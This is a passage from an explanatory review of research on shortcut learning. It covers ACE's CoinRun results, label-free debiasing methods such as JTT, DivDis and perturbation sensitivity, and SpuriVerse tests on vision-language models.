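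In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) worked with a program that plays a simple video game instead of a classifier. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. Their algorithm, ACE, used unlabelled pictures from 50 new levels to produce both candidate rewards. A person then chose between two pictures, one typical of each reward.

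| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after the person's choice | 71.70% |

The paper calls the last result more than a four-fold improvement, measured as the gain over a player that always moves right (16.20 points against 3.63). That measure is reasonable because such a player already gets most of the coins by accident, but ACE still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. The paper describes ACE as "a proprietary algorithm" and doesn't give its training objective, so nobody could repeat the experiment from the paper alone. Group DRO and DivDis are much easier to check, because their papers give the objectives and settings and link to the code. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues,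 2025) is a later paper about ACE itself. It starts from the same limit, that a complete correlation leaves the right rule undetermined.

A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts was hopeful about producing candidate rules but asked what should happen next in more capable systems. A person can look at two pictures from an image classifier, but an abstract concept may have no picture.

### When nobody knows the shortcut in advance

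Most remedies still assume that somebody has already found the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares ways of correcting classifiers, and all but one of them need group labels. Methods that train without these labels have often still used them to choose their settings. Lee and colleagues report that JTT, a method that trains twice, reached 86.7 percent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group when researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, but 62.5 percent when they chose them by average accuracy. With the same change, DivDis fell only from 85.6 to 81.0 percent. On the celebrity faces, however, DivDis reached 55.0 percent either way, while JTT reached 81.1 percent when group labels were used to choose its settings and 40.6 percent when they were not.

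Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a method that uses no group labels at any stage. A fully trained network gets nearly all its training pictures right, so the loss can no longer be used to find the ones that break the shortcut. But the network classifies most pictures by a shared rule and memorises the exceptions by details particular to each one, so its answers for the exceptions change more easily when the pictures are altered. Kumar therefore alters every training picture in the same way and looks for answers that change. Training again with more weight on those pictures raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when the same procedure used the true group labels.

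This is a promising result, but Waterbirds has one large, known shortcut, and the method depends on finding exceptions to it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) proposes an even simpler remedy, larger training steps, and it too says that the exceptions allow a learner to avoid the shortcut. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) concludes that existing methods still perform poorly when the training set has very few exceptions.

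Another approach is to train on many known shortcuts in the hope that models also learn to avoid unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests this on two models that answer questions about pictures, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers gave the models extra training in which the share of shortcut examples varied from 0 to 100 percent, then tested them on types of shortcut that the training had left out. As the share rose, both models did better on the new types but worse on ordinary pictures. The researchers suggest that the models may have relied on shortcuts for their high scores on ordinary pictures. A simpler possible reason is that the rest of the extra training consisted of random examples from the ordinary benchmarks, so models given more shortcut examples had less practice on ordinary ones.
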